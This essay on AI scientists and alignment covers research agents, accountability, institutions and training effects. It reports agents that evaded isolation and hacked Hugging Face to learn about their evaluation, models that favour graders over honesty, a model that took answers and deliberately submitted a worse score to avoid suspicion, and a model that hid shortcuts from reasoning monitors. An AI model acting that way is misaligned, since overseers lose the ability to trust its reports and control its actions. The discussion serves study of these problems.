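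AlphaFold2 provides the best evidence that AI can broaden research. In July 2021, it gave biologists access to hundreds of thousands of predicted protein structures. In *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, Hill and Stein (2026) found that basic research on proteins with no previously known structure rose afterward by 15 to 40% relative to research on proteins that already had one. They have so far found no similar shift in early drug development. The rise in basic research fits Hao and colleagues' explanation that scientists go where the data are. If they do, an AI that supplies data on neglected subjects can draw them to those subjects.

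AI scientists also propose ideas themselves. Tang and Yang (2026), in *AI Research Agents Narrow Scientific Exploration*, generated 219,655 ideas in 155 research areas, using five methods and five language models. Each attempt started from five published papers, and the instructions asked for novelty, in one case for ideas "unlike anything seen before". The ideas were on average 7.5% less varied than human papers from the same areas. They also stayed closer to the starting papers than later human work did (average distance 0.322, against 0.410). The second comparison is slightly biased against the AI ideas, because the human papers only had to cite one of the five starting papers and might have taken their main idea from elsewhere.

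GPT-5.4, the only proprietary model in the test, produced the least varied ideas, so better general ability did not obviously help. Training for variety may do more. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), researchers trained a small model to be original, and a score for how evenly its proposals covered seven types of research rose from 0.738 to 0.943. AI may also change human scientists' incentives. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes economic models by Joshua Gans in which moderately capable AI makes familiar areas easier to explore, so scientists stay in them, while sufficiently capable AI leads scientists to more novel work.

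### Do agents choose questions worth asking?

Variety is valuable only if some of the ideas are good. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) tested this with Station, a simulated research community in which six agents choose their own projects, run experiments and read one another's papers. A supervisor agent makes each agent commit to a project for a minimum period. Every 50 rounds, the agents must also pause to reflect on their work, often by considering how a human researcher in the field would see it.

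Du and Chung gave the agents the main questions from three recent machine-learning papers but withheld the findings. Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, and AI Scientist-v2 rediscovered 14.4% to 20.6%, depending on its underlying model. For one of the papers, Du and Chung asked one of its authors to rate the 24 agent proposals that did not overlap with its findings. The author scored 18 of them (75%) 1 or 2 out of 5, commenting that they focused on minor details and that resolving these would reveal little about the main question.

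Du and Chung attribute part of the problem to the streetlight effect, the tendency to search where it is easiest to look. In a task about how neural networks remember past inputs, for example, the agents often worked on improving memory performance, which was easy to measure, and neglected the harder question of how the memory worked.

One person's ratings of 24 proposals are weak evidence. Leaving out the proposals that overlapped with the paper probably removed some of the best, and nobody rated human proposals for comparison. Chung also co-wrote the paper, so the ratings were not fully independent of the Station team. In a larger test by Xuemei Gu and Mario Krenn, 110 research group leaders rated 4,400 AI-generated ideas across many fields, and nearly a quarter of the ideas scored 4 or 5 out of 5. Agents seem to produce some good questions and many poor ones, and to still need help telling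 them apart.

These tests also measure only what experts find interesting, which is close to Polanyi's standard. They don't show whether patients or taxpayers would choose the same questions, which Kitcher's standard requires.

### When a prediction changes what scientists do

Some systems leave the research to people but recommend what to study next. Khosrowi, in *Automating Pursuitworthiness*, argues that developers wrongly present these systems as if they only made predictions. A useful recommendation changes what scientists do. Recommendations might speed up good research, lead scientists to good ideas they would have missed, or save them from bad projects. They might also draw scientists into worthless projects or away from good ones.

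It is hard to measure how well a system predicts promising research topics, because its predictions can influence what scientists study. Suppose a system lists ten topics, and scientists would have studied four of them anyway. If funders start to favour topics on the list, scientists may study nine. The system's accuracy appears to have risen from 40% to 90%, but the topics are no better. To find out whether the list helps, someone would have to give it to some research groups and withhold it from others, then compare the quality of their work.

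Khosrowi's second concern is hidden values. A system that learns from past publications to predict which ideas scientists will connect next also learns about funding, fashion and professional networks. It may rate an idea highly because well-connected researchers are likely to pursue it. Recommending the idea for that reason assumes that researchers should pursue whatever they are likely to pursue.

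People could set the goals and values and leave the machine to find the best way to serve them. Khosrowi thinks this division of labour is too simple because people often discover what they value as the research proceeds. Concerns about biased algorithms, for example, grew out of machine-learning research and then changed its direction. Scientists in a hurry to publish may also skip the discussion of values and follow the machine's recommendations. The division of labour can still work, but these objections suggest that people should review the goals at regular intervals and have the power to change them.

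### When an automated finding does harm

The people who choose the research are not always the ones who should answer for its results. Suppose an automated system wrongly reports that a chemical is harmless, a journal publishes the report, a manufacturer uses the chemical in food packaging, and customers fall ill. At least four parties could share the blame:

- The developer built the system and chose its defaults, including how much evidence it required. It is also the only party that could correct the error in every copy, but it may have had no idea that anyone would use the system to test food packaging.
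- The operator, here the laboratory that ran the system, chose the question and could have read the logs or repeated the test. It may have had no means of detecting a flaw deep inside the model.
- The user, here the manufacturer, knew that people would eat from the packaging and so should have demanded strong evidence. Its defence is that it relied on a published study.
- The publisher gave the report credibility and could have insisted on seeing the code and logs. But peer review has never guaranteed that a result is true.

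The fairest test is who could have prevented the harm, given what they knew and controlled. If the developer hid a known defect, it should bear most of the blame. The manufacturer should bear most of it if it took "probably harmless in rats" in the report to mean "safe for children".

When responsibility is shared this widely, each party can blame the other three. A sensible default would be to hold the operator responsible first, because it decided to run the study and is usually easy to identify. The operator could then recover its costs from the developer if the system was defective. This could be hard on a small university laboratory, which might need insurance and a contract requiring the developer to supply full records.

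Jamieson and McNutt's *Safeguarding the Norms and Values of Science* explains five principles from an expert group that met at Sunnylands in California. The principles make clear that humans are responsible, but they do not specify which humans. Under these principles, scientists should disclose their use of AI, verify its output, document AI-generated data, attend to ethics and fairness, and keep monitoring the effects with public involvement. Jamieson and McNutt also note that science credits authors for a specific part of the work and holds them accountable for that part.

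### Can a human in the loop answer for the work?

Many policies try to solve the problem by requiring a "human in the loop", a person who checks or approves what the system does. Leonel da Silva, Du and Eyal (2026), in *Scientists might be reaffirming the relevance of human oversight*, doubt that this is enough. They draw on Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 article *Ironies of Automation*, which observed that automation leaves people to handle rare and serious failures while depriving them of the practice they need to handle them well. For example, a chemist who has never run a reaction by hand may not notice when a robot gets one wrong.

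Their main example is A-Lab, a materials laboratory in California whose team announced in 2023 that it had made 41 new compounds in under three weeks. The chemists Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop reanalysed the results and found that none of the compounds was new and that many of the apparent discoveries came from errors in analysis or interpretation. *Nature* later published a formal correction. The paper had human authors and had passed peer review, yet outsiders found the problem. But named people had to respond to the criticism and correct the record, which is a good reason to keep humans accountable even when they cannot catch every mistake.

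It is unfair to hold someone responsible for work they had no real chance to check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. For example, a technician who has three seconds to approve each experiment can't check it properly, so their role is mainly to take the blame if something goes wrong.

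But a person can answer for a process without checking every result. Suppose 2% of a system's results contain a serious error. A scientist who examines 50 results at random has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of selecting at least one faulty result. With 150 results, the chance is 95%. The scientist could then reasonably take responsibility for choosing the sample size, investigating the errors and stopping the system when there are too many.

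This works only if the scientist can recognise an error, which is difficult when the system's reasoning is opaque. An independent test, such as a second laboratory repeating a measurement, can sometimes replace an explanation. If the reasoning is opaque and no independent test exists, nobody can honestly vouch for the result, and the operator should not let anyone rely on it for a decision that could hurt people.

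### Who gets the credit?

The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* treats credit and responsibility as inseparable and assigns both only to humans. Human authors remain solely responsible for the correctness of their arguments and for citing earlier work. They should also disclose the tools they used and make a special effort to find the sources behind an AI's output, because AI models often fail to cite the work they draw on.

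A paper needs to name a person who will answer for it, because a model cannot resign, apologise or pay damages. One reason to list the model as an author as well is that readers would learn where the proof came from, but they could also learn this from a disclosure statement.

In *The Leiden Declaration*, the blogger profbachman points out a problem that the recommendations don't solve. Mathematicians cite the results they use directly, but usually not the older results behind them. If AI produces most of the new proofs, later papers will mainly cite AI proofs, and the human work those proofs depend on will gradually disappear from citations. Software that traces the full chain of dependencies could help, although somebody would still have to decide how much credit to give results far back in the chain.

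It can also be hard to tell what a machine discovered by itself. Suppose a university team discusses unpublished results with an AI model, and the model's developer later announces that its agents have found the same thing. The developer might have trained the model on the team's conversations, or its staff might have steered the agents towards the answer.

Both groups could also have made the discovery independently, as scientists often have. Even then, the university team would deserve recognition for its earlier work, and the credit due to the agents' search would depend on how much people guided it. A complete record of what the agents read and what people told them could resolve much of this, but the developer would hold it, so an outside investigator would need access. The risk of such a dispute also gives scientists a reason not to share unpublished ideas with a competing company's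 model, whatever the company's privacy rules.

### Törnberg on institutions for machine science

Journals, funders and reviewers developed their rules for human researchers, who work slowly and have reputations to protect. Thais and colleagues' "systemic alignment" is about reforming such institutions. In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) goes further and asks what rules would suit a large population of research agents.

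Törnberg separates collective capability, which is what a group of agents can accomplish, from collective alignment, which is whether the group keeps to the goals and limits people have set. In a July 2026 incident, cooperation made a group of agents more capable but less aligned. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation during OpenAI's cybersecurity tests found an unauthorised way to communicate. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, divided up the work and achieved things that single agents probably could not have. But about 700 of them took part in breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to get information about how OpenAI was evaluating them.

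Törnberg proposes seven principles and applies each to science. The first, reciprocity, would require anyone whose agents submit papers to supply reviews in return. If each paper needs three reviews, an operator who submits 100 papers would have to supply 300. This would limit a human team, whose reviews take time, but an operator's agents could produce 300 worthless reviews overnight. Törnberg recognises this risk and suggests reviewing the reviews. A simple cap on each person's submissions would be easier to run, but it would hold back careful scientists along with careless ones. Törnberg also wants editors to earn their authority by making good decisions, and wants others to be able to challenge those decisions through an independent appeal.

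Another principle is to judge whether a result is sound separately from whether it is important. Journals usually judge both, so replications and negative results often go unpublished. Törnberg would publish every sound result and use importance only to decide which ones deserve attention. This seems a clear improvement for automated science, where storing a modest result takes almost no resources and leaving a failed experiment unpublished may lead other agents to repeat it.

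Reviews should also be independent. Suppose each of three reviewers has a 20% chance of missing an error. If they are independent, all three will miss it 0.8% of the time (0.2³). If they are copies of one model with the same blind spot, they could all miss it as much as 20% of the time. Törnberg therefore wants reviewers to come from different operators and, where possible, different model families, and to record their opinions before seeing anyone else's. Publication would be provisional, replication and criticism would be rewarded, and each correction would link to the later papers that had relied on the mistake.

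The principle of human direction combines Kitcher's view with Polanyi's. People would set the main goals and acceptable risks, and agents would decide how to pursue the goals, with some freedom for open-ended exploration. Törnberg adds that human authority must be accountable to the people it affects. The principle leaves open how to choose those people and settle their disagreements, which was already the difficulty with Kitcher's ideal.

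The last principle is to keep testing and revising the rules, because nobody knows whether the other principles will work. Törnberg derived them from research on human institutions, and agents may respond to rewards and penalties differently than people do. He proposes giving matched groups of agents the same tasks under different rules, then measuring capability and alignment separately. Such experiments could show whether agents keep to their goals, but not whether the goals are legitimate. Törnberg has also built MoltJournal, a journal for research agents that puts five of the principles into practice. He presents it as an illustration and reports no results from it. Since he runs the journal, other researchers should evaluate it.

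### What the EU AI Act exempts

The European Union's AI Act largely exempts scientific systems. Article 2(6) excludes AI systems and models developed and put into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development", along with their output. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amendments to the Act, mainly to delay and simplify other duties, but did not propose changing this exemption.

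A drug company that built an AI scientist purely for its own research would therefore probably fall outside the Act. The Act would usually still cover the general-purpose model underneath, because its developer sells it for many other uses. It would also cover a system that the company later used to diagnose patients. Laws on laboratory safety, clinical trials and personal data apply in any case.

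The exemption protects academic freedom and spares small research groups a lot of paperwork. But it depends on a system's purpose, not its danger. The Act can strictly regulate a program that sorts job applications, but may exempt one that designs new viruses if its only purpose is research. A better rule would keep the exemption for most research but withdraw it from systems that can design or make dangerous biological agents.

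## How does aligning a scientific system differ from aligning a general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Act treats a system built only for research differently from the general-purpose model it is built on. Researchers disagree about whether alignment should make the same distinction. Some think science needs its own alignment field, while others expect that whatever makes AI safe and honest in general will work in science too. A third view is that any AI should follow the norms of the role it fills, which would make science one case among many.

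If general alignment is enough, a laboratory can adopt a well-behaved model and concentrate on the science. Otherwise, someone has to write extra norms, train the model to follow them and test whether it does.

### Three positions

Thais and colleagues argue that science needs its own alignment because the qualities general alignment aims for, being helpful, harmless and honest for every kind of user, are too broad to guarantee good research. Training on people's approval can also make a model sycophantic, so that it agrees with mistaken users instead of correcting them. They cite critics who doubt that a general system can reliably tell helpful answers from harmful ones across so many situations, however much human feedback it is trained on.

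The case for general alignment draws on a 2023 survey by Ji and colleagues, which proposed four principles (RICE): robustness, interpretability, controllability and ethicality. An automated scientist needs all four. It should work reliably in unfamiliar conditions, people should be able to understand and stop it, and it should respect moral norms. A shared alignment effort would also be more efficient than separate ones for science, medicine and law.

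Thais and colleagues reply that the same word, such as "explanation", can imply different standards in different settings. Someone refused a loan may have a good enough explanation once they know which debts counted against them, but a biologist who wants an explanation of protein folding needs a mechanism. Experts in each field have also built up a shared sense, which general principles don't supply, of which findings are meaningful and which are probably errors.

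This reply is stronger against four one-word principles than against alignment research as a whole. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos et al., 2025), a review of 172 papers from a search that ran to November 2023, defines value alignment as an ongoing process of putting abstract values into practice "in diverse contexts". By that definition, adapting a system to science is already part of general alignment. But the review also finds that guidelines for AI often state values so vaguely that developers have to interpret them. Someone still has to work out what honesty requires in a clinical trial, whether or not that work counts as general alignment.

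Two well-known papers set out the role-based view. *In Conversation with Artificial Intelligence* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2023) argues that the norms of good conversation depend on its purpose. An invented fact is a fault in an answer about physics but not in a short story. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that AI should meet standards appropriate to its social role, and that the people with a stake in it should negotiate those standards. It rejects the aim of satisfying the preferences of a user, a developer or even humanity as a whole. A general-purpose assistant also has a role, so on this view its standards are not a neutral baseline to which a scientific system adds more.

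The difficulty is settling what a role requires. In *Acceptable Misalignment*, van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026) list the obstacles, drawing on Zhi-Xuan's paper and others. Somebody has to choose the values, and involving everyone is impractical. A short list leaves a lot to interpretation, while a long one may contain conflicts. Values also change over time. Science has an advantage because it already has journals, societies and ethics committees where people debate its norms, though they do not always agree.

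### Dropping three data points

A hypothetical example shows how the positions differ in practice. Suppose 40 people take a new blood-pressure drug and a placebo in turn, and a researcher asks an AI agent to analyse the results. Their blood pressure is on average 2.77 points lower on the drug than on the placebo, and the standard deviation of this difference across participants is 10 points. The p-value is 0.08, above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. The researcher asks the agent to drop three participants, and the p-value falls to 0.03.

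It takes surprisingly little to produce this change. The test statistic is the average difference divided by its standard error, which is 10/√n for n people (treating the standard deviation as fixed):

- With all 40 people: 2.77 ÷ (10/√40) = 1.75, so p = 0.08.
- Without the three: 3.57 ÷ (10/√37) = 2.17, so p = 0.03.

Removing the three people raises the average from 2.77 to 3.57 if their blood pressure was about 7 points higher on the drug than on the placebo. They would then be only about one standard deviation from the average, and a group of 40 should include about six people at least that far from it in the same direction. The researcher could pick three of those six and call them outliers.

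An agent that simply obeyed would delete the three and report the new result. Readers would get a false impression of the evidence even if every number in the paper were correct.

An agent that only tried to avoid harm would have to consider what the data were about. It would have some reason to object in a drug trial, because patients might take a drug that does nothing, but hardly any in a study of tomato yields, although the statistical fault would be the same. It might also refuse when the researcher had a good reason for the exclusion.

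Under research norms, the agent should ask why the researcher wants to exclude these three people and when they made that decision. If the equipment log shows that the pressure cuff was leaking during the three people's visits, the agent should check the other 37 for the same fault and then exclude the three. If the team wrote down a rule for exclusions before the trial, the agent should follow it. If the only reason is the p-value, the agent should keep all 40 people in the main result. It can still run the calculation without the three and report it as a secondary result, because readers should know that the conclusion depends on three fairly ordinary participants.

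The written rule would be easy to check if it were public. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (Bisht, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every AI scientist register its hypotheses in a central repository before it runs a simulation or an automated laboratory test. Human researchers often resist registration because of the extra paperwork, but an automated system could register a hypothesis with one command. Bisht and colleagues think registration matters more for machines because they can test so many hypotheses that chance findings would overwhelm peer review.

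Much of what Thais and colleagues ask for may be ordinary honesty, which general alignment already covers, combined with knowledge of the field. An honest assistant would not help to mislead readers, and judging whether a 7-point rise is an outlier takes statistical skill, not special values.

But honesty alone does not determine which task the agent is doing. If a lecturer asked it to drop the same three points to show students how p-hacking works, it should do so without objecting. The request, the data and the model would be the same, and only the role would differ. The role-based view explains this better than either of the others, but under it a researcher could get the misleading result by pretending to be a lecturer.

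### Whom the system serves, and by what rules

The two alignment problems might differ in six ways. A difference is one of degree if both problems have a feature but one has more of it, and one of kind if only one problem has it.

A principal is the person or body on whose behalf a system acts. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) points out that the principal could be the user, the designer, the company or the people a system affects, so calling a system "aligned" leaves unclear whom it is aligned with. LaCroix distinguishes three sources of misalignment: a badly specified objective, information that the principal lacks, and conflict between principals. Fixing one does not guarantee progress on the others. For example, the blood-pressure agent could do exactly what the researcher wants and let the researcher inspect every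 step, but still fail the patients.

Aligning a scientific system differs only in degree from aligning a general-purpose AI, in that more of its obligations are to people other than the user. When an assistant plans a holiday, the user is usually the person affected by the result. A scientific report is mainly for readers who gave the system no instructions, and the user has no right to waive those readers' interest in the truth. A general-purpose AI also has obligations to readers, such as investors, when it drafts a company's accounts.

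The difference in how well norms are documented is also only one of degree. Many scientific norms are already written down, whereas people's general preferences are hard to specify, as Thais and colleagues point out. But these written norms cover the principles of science much better than its practice. Bisht and colleagues describe how much laboratory knowledge never reaches a journal, such as the unpublished adjustments that some published procedures need. An experienced researcher may notice that a result looks too clean without being able to explain why.

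The literature also leaves out most failed experiments, though they can be very useful. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a machine-learning model trained on unpublished failures was better than experienced chemists at choosing conditions for making new compounds. An AI scientist could therefore learn all the written norms and still lack the judgement to apply them.

### How late the feedback comes

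Bisht and colleagues argue that autonomous research becomes harder as it takes more time and work to find out that a result is wrong. A proof checker can reject a faulty proof within seconds. Calculating whether a material should be stable takes hours and gives only a proxy for the answer. Trying to make the material can take months, and someone then has to interpret the result.

Delayed feedback matters more when a system works quickly. If an agent completes 20 studies a day and replicating a study takes six months, the agent will have issued about 3,600 reports before anyone learns whether the first was right. A fault in the agent's method could affect all of them.

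General-purpose AI has this problem too. Someone who gets bad career advice may not find out for years, if ever. Science has one advantage, because a material either forms or does not, whereas a user may remain happy with a bad answer. The difference is again one of degree, and the wait for feedback varies more within science, from seconds to years, than it typically does between science and other work. An agent that proves theorems may have more in common with a coding assistant than with an agent that studies ageing, which is a reason not to treat scientific alignment as a single problem.

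### Knowledge that nobody can take back

An automated scientist can discover new dangerous information, such as a way to make a virus more contagious, and once it publishes the method, nobody can withdraw it. A general-purpose AI can also spread dangerous information, but in its everyday work that information usually exists somewhere already. If a chatbot gives bad advice, its developer can correct the model, and the harm is usually limited to the people who followed the advice.

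Creating knowledge differs in kind from passing it on, but this distinction does not neatly separate scientific systems from general-purpose ones. A general-purpose model also creates knowledge when someone gives it an open research problem. A developer who wants to control this risk should therefore consider both what people use a model for and whether it is sold as a scientific tool.

A recipe for a deadly pathogen could satisfy all five norms that Thais and colleagues propose for scientific AI, so scientific alignment as they define it does not ensure restraint. They present their proposal as a complement to existing alignment work, and it most needs that work to make systems withhold dangerous results like this one.

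### Honest reports and unexpected results

Honesty in conversation mostly concerns what a system asserts, but in research a true statement can mislead because how strongly it supports a conclusion depends on what else the researcher tried. While someone who asks for an advertising slogan doesn't need to see the rejected drafts, a reader told that a drug had an effect with p = 0.03 needs to know if the researcher ran 19 other analyses. If the drug is useless, 20 independent tests will probably give at least one result below 0.05.

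Scientific systems and general-purpose AI have the same underlying duty not to leave people with a false belief. The difference is one of degree, but it is large, because in science meeting that duty requires a full record of the work, including the parts that failed.

Finally, new research is hard to judge. People who train an assistant can often recognise a good answer, but nobody has the answer to an open research question, and a result that contradicts the experts may be a mistake or a discovery. In 1982, Dan Shechtman saw a pattern of five-fold symmetry in a crystal, which crystallographers considered impossible. They were hostile to the finding for several years, and he received a Nobel Prize for it in 2011. Bisht and colleagues think a statistical model would probably have discarded the observation because it disagreed with the training data.

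They also cite a 2025 experiment in which language models doing simulated research could extend known results but consistently missed anomalies that should have made them abandon a hypothesis. The blood-pressure trial could contain such an anomaly. Perhaps the drug raises blood pressure in people with a particular gene, and the three participants the researcher wants to drop are the first sign of it.

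Novelty makes scientific work different in kind from everyday assistance, but other fields involve novelty too. Van Lier and colleagues write about robots that keep learning after they leave the factory, and whose designers cannot foresee what they will learn. They conclude that full alignment is impossible and that designers should instead make the remaining misalignment acceptable, meaning that the risk from it is limited and justified and that people can revise their assessment of that risk. They compare this to a playground, where the builder cannot stop children from falling but can limit the height and soften the ground. An automated scientist could similarly be free to propose strange hypotheses but have only a few, safe ways to test them.

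So the two differences of kind separate discovery from routine help, and systems outside science also make discoveries. This favours the role-based view over the claim that science is a special case. But a role's norms only describe how a system should behave. Whether it behaves that way depends on its training, where aligning a scientific system and aligning a general-purpose AI have much in common.

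### What an AI scientist inherits from its base model

Most AI scientists consist of a general-purpose model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model instructions, runs its tools and records the results. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García and colleagues investigated which matters more. They paired three models with two scaffolds and ran the combinations more than 25,000 times on tasks from eight areas, such as simulating molecules and identifying unknown ions in a solution. They also measured the models' knowledge and reasoning with separate questions.

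In Ríos-García and colleagues' statistical model of agents' success, reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variation, the task and its scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for only 1.5%. The agents gathered evidence and then ignored it in 68% of the runs analysed, and they revised a belief after evidence against it in only 26%. In a further experiment, agents started with steps from an earlier successful run. On tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, this helped only when the steps covered nearly the whole solution.

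If these results hold generally, a laboratory cannot make a careless model do careful science by giving it better instructions. But the models, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, are now old. The two scaffolds were also fairly basic and differed mainly in how the agent called its tools, so they were unlikely to have much effect. Task success is also different from honesty, and the guidelines and progress checks in Kirgis and colleagues' system may have made Claude Opus 4.8 more honest than it was elsewhere.

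More recent work suggests that models carry some habits from task to task more reliably than others. *DISCERN* (2026) ranked models on several kinds of scientific task and measured how well the rankings agreed, on a scale where 1 means they were identical. The rankings agreed closely on how much text the models generated and how much code they ran (0.89 to 0.95), but much less on how well they judged evidence and on their hypotheses (0.09 to 0.57). A model that weighs evidence well in one setting may do it badly in another. This supports Thais and colleagues on the practical point that a laboratory should test a model on the laboratory's own kind of research, even if the model does well on general tests.

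Different kinds of misbehavior in a model may also be connected. The Alignment Forum post *why do models task game* reports that models that cheat more on agent tasks also tend to make up more answers to impossible questions, such as how to use a software tool that does not exist. The post calls this weak evidence of a general tendency, because the correlation could have another cause, such as the priorities of the companies that trained the models. If the tendency is general, training a model to admit ignorance in ordinary conversation might also make it more honest when it does science.

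Automated scientific systems that do not use a language model, such as Adam, avoid this inheritance. Thais and colleagues argue that scientists could not escape the alignment problem by building only specialised tools, because somebody would still have to decide what counts as good work for each tool. They add that separate groups would duplicate this effort or reach inconsistent standards.

### Learning to please the grader

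Developers train models by reinforcement learning, in which an automated grader scores the model's attempts and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model may learn to do either what its developers want or what it predicts the grader will reward. Developers cannot tell which it has learned as long as the grader rewards the right things.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to separate them. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents saying that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents saying the reverse. They then gave each copy a coding task it could complete only by breaking a promise to its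 supervisor.

The late version broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completion, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A model that followed the company's leaders would have shown the opposite pattern, breaking the promise more often when the leaders preferred finishing the task. For a version from earlier in training, the rates were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points.

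Højmark and colleagues also found that the trend towards siding with the grader was stronger on some tasks than others. Their results show that ordinary training for ability can produce the problem, but not how often a released model would behave this way, because these versions had no safety training.

An AI scientist may be especially prone to reasoning about how its work will be graded. Højmark and colleagues note that a model might try to satisfy the user in ordinary chat, but reason about graders in agent tasks that resemble its training. Research on a computer, with code to run and a score to improve, looks a lot like that training. An automated reviewer is also a grader, so a model that seeks its approval has an incentive to write a convincing paper whether or not the result is true. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos, in which the model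 gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

Broader training may not solve this, even if meeting many graders keeps a model from learning the quirks of one. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during reinforcement learning. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, including working out what the grader rewards. If so, training an AI scientist on chemistry, biology and physics together could teach it to satisfy graders in general before it learned the standards of any one field.

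### Learning to hide shortcuts

Google found evidence that reading a model's written reasoning and penalising plans to cheat can backfire. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a passage on this from the safety report for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model. The passage describes a small training run, separate from any released model, in which the penalty affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent, but signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

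If the number of shortcuts rose in line with those signs, there would have been 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model did not mention would have risen from about 11 to about 46. In a similar run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model mentioned its shortcuts about as often as before, which suggests that the penalty made it mention them less. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the episode as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

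Hidden shortcuts are a problem for any AI, but they are especially harmful in research, where auditors rely on logs to detect misconduct. If a developer penalised an AI scientist whenever it wrote "dropping these three points would give a significant result", the AI might stop writing the sentence but still drop the points. It seems safer to penalise the unjustified exclusion and not the reasoning, even though this makes some misconduct harder to catch.

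Cheating by AI models may be becoming less of a problem. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. That would immediately help AI scientists built on those models, which is the best practical argument for general alignment. But a model that has learned what graders look for may also do well on tests for cheating, so laboratories should still compare its reports with its code and data.

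### How preference training narrows ideas

Some training that improves a general-purpose assistant may make it a worse scientist. Human raters tend to like what is familiar, so training on their preferences rewards conventional answers. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kirk and colleagues, which found that this kind of training reduces the variety of a model's answers. Less variety does little harm when someone asks a routine question, but in research it can steer the system away from unpopular ideas, a few of which will turn out to be right.

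Bisht and colleagues looked for signs of this in 12 leading models from four companies. They gave the models 102 papers, about half on materials science and half on biology, and asked for new hypotheses extending each one. They measured how similar the hypotheses were in meaning, on a scale where 1 is the most similar. For the materials papers, hypotheses from different companies' models scored 0.64 on average, and repeated attempts by a single model scored 0.72. For biology, the figures were 0.69 and 0.76.

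A laboratory therefore gains little variety by asking several models. Bisht and colleagues also calculated the effective number of different hypotheses in a set of ten, which would be 1 if all ten were the same and 10 if they had nothing in common. For materials hypotheses, this number was 2.9 when all ten came from one model and only 3.6 when each came from a different model. For biology hypotheses, it rose from 2.6 to 3.1.

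The experiment shows that models converge but doesn't establish why. The models learn from much of the same literature and from similar human preferences, and either could explain this. Bisht and colleagues say only that the result is consistent with preference training as a cause. Any hypotheses about the same paper will also share some of its vocabulary, so a comparison with human scientists would make the scores easier to interpret. The study by Kirk and colleagues is better evidence about the cause because it examined the training directly.

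Narrowness can also spread from one model to another. Developers often train one model, the student, on the output of another, the teacher. Bisht and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment in which a student acquired one of its teacher's tendencies by training only on sequences of numbers. The two shared a base model, and the effect largely vanished when the base models differed. An AI scientist trained on the output of a closely related model might therefore inherit a preference for conventional ideas even if its own developer never used human ratings.

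Bisht and colleagues suggest training a model to reproduce the full range of the raters' views, and including many experts among the raters. Another remedy is to treat generating ideas and reporting results as separate roles within the same system. When an AI scientist looks for explanations of why three people's blood pressure rose on the drug, it should consider ideas that most experts would dismiss. When it writes up the trial, it should report all 40 participants and keep untested explanations out of its conclusions.

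## Could scientific ideals help to make general-purpose AI safe?

Scientist AI, a proposal for making AI safe in general, also separates inventing ideas from judging whether they are true. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a system that would explain and predict the world but have no goals of its own. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, founded the nonprofit LawZero in Montreal in 2025 to build it.

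Bengio and colleagues worry that the way developers train AI can give it goals nobody chose. Imitating human text may teach a model human drives, and rewarding it for results may teach it to seize control of the reward. Almost any goal also gives an agent a reason to avoid being switched off. They think an agent is dangerous only if it has intelligence, affordances (the actions open to it) and goal-directedness. Their Scientist AI would be intelligent but have no goals, and it could do little except answer questions.

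### Theories and answers

The system has two parts. A world model proposes theories about what causes what, and an inference machine uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The weight of each theory depends on how simple it is and how well it fits the data:

weight of theory ∝ 2⁻ᴸ × P(data given the theory)

L is the length of the theory in bits, so each extra bit halves the theory's weight. The inference machine answers a question by taking a weighted average of all the theories' predictions.

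Suppose two theories explain everything known about a new solvent equally well. One implies a 0.1% chance that heating it will cause an explosion, and the other, which is two bits longer, implies 40%. Their weights are 0.8 and 0.2, so the averaged probability of an explosion is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 40%, or about 8%. A network trained in the usual way might learn only the first theory and output 0.1%. Averaging over theories is the main protection against overconfidence, and it makes the machine much like the scientist Jeffrey wanted, who reports probabilities and leaves the decision to others.

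Nobody can list every possible theory, so neural networks have to approximate the calculation. Bengio and colleagues suggest training one network to generate theories in proportion to their weight, instead of looking only for the best one. The theories can then generate artificial examples for training the inference machine. They compare this to Go. The rules fit on a page of code, but playing well takes a large network, which can learn from games generated with those rules. As of 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on short theories in particular fields. The search is also not guaranteed to find the right theory, and the same is true of human scientists.

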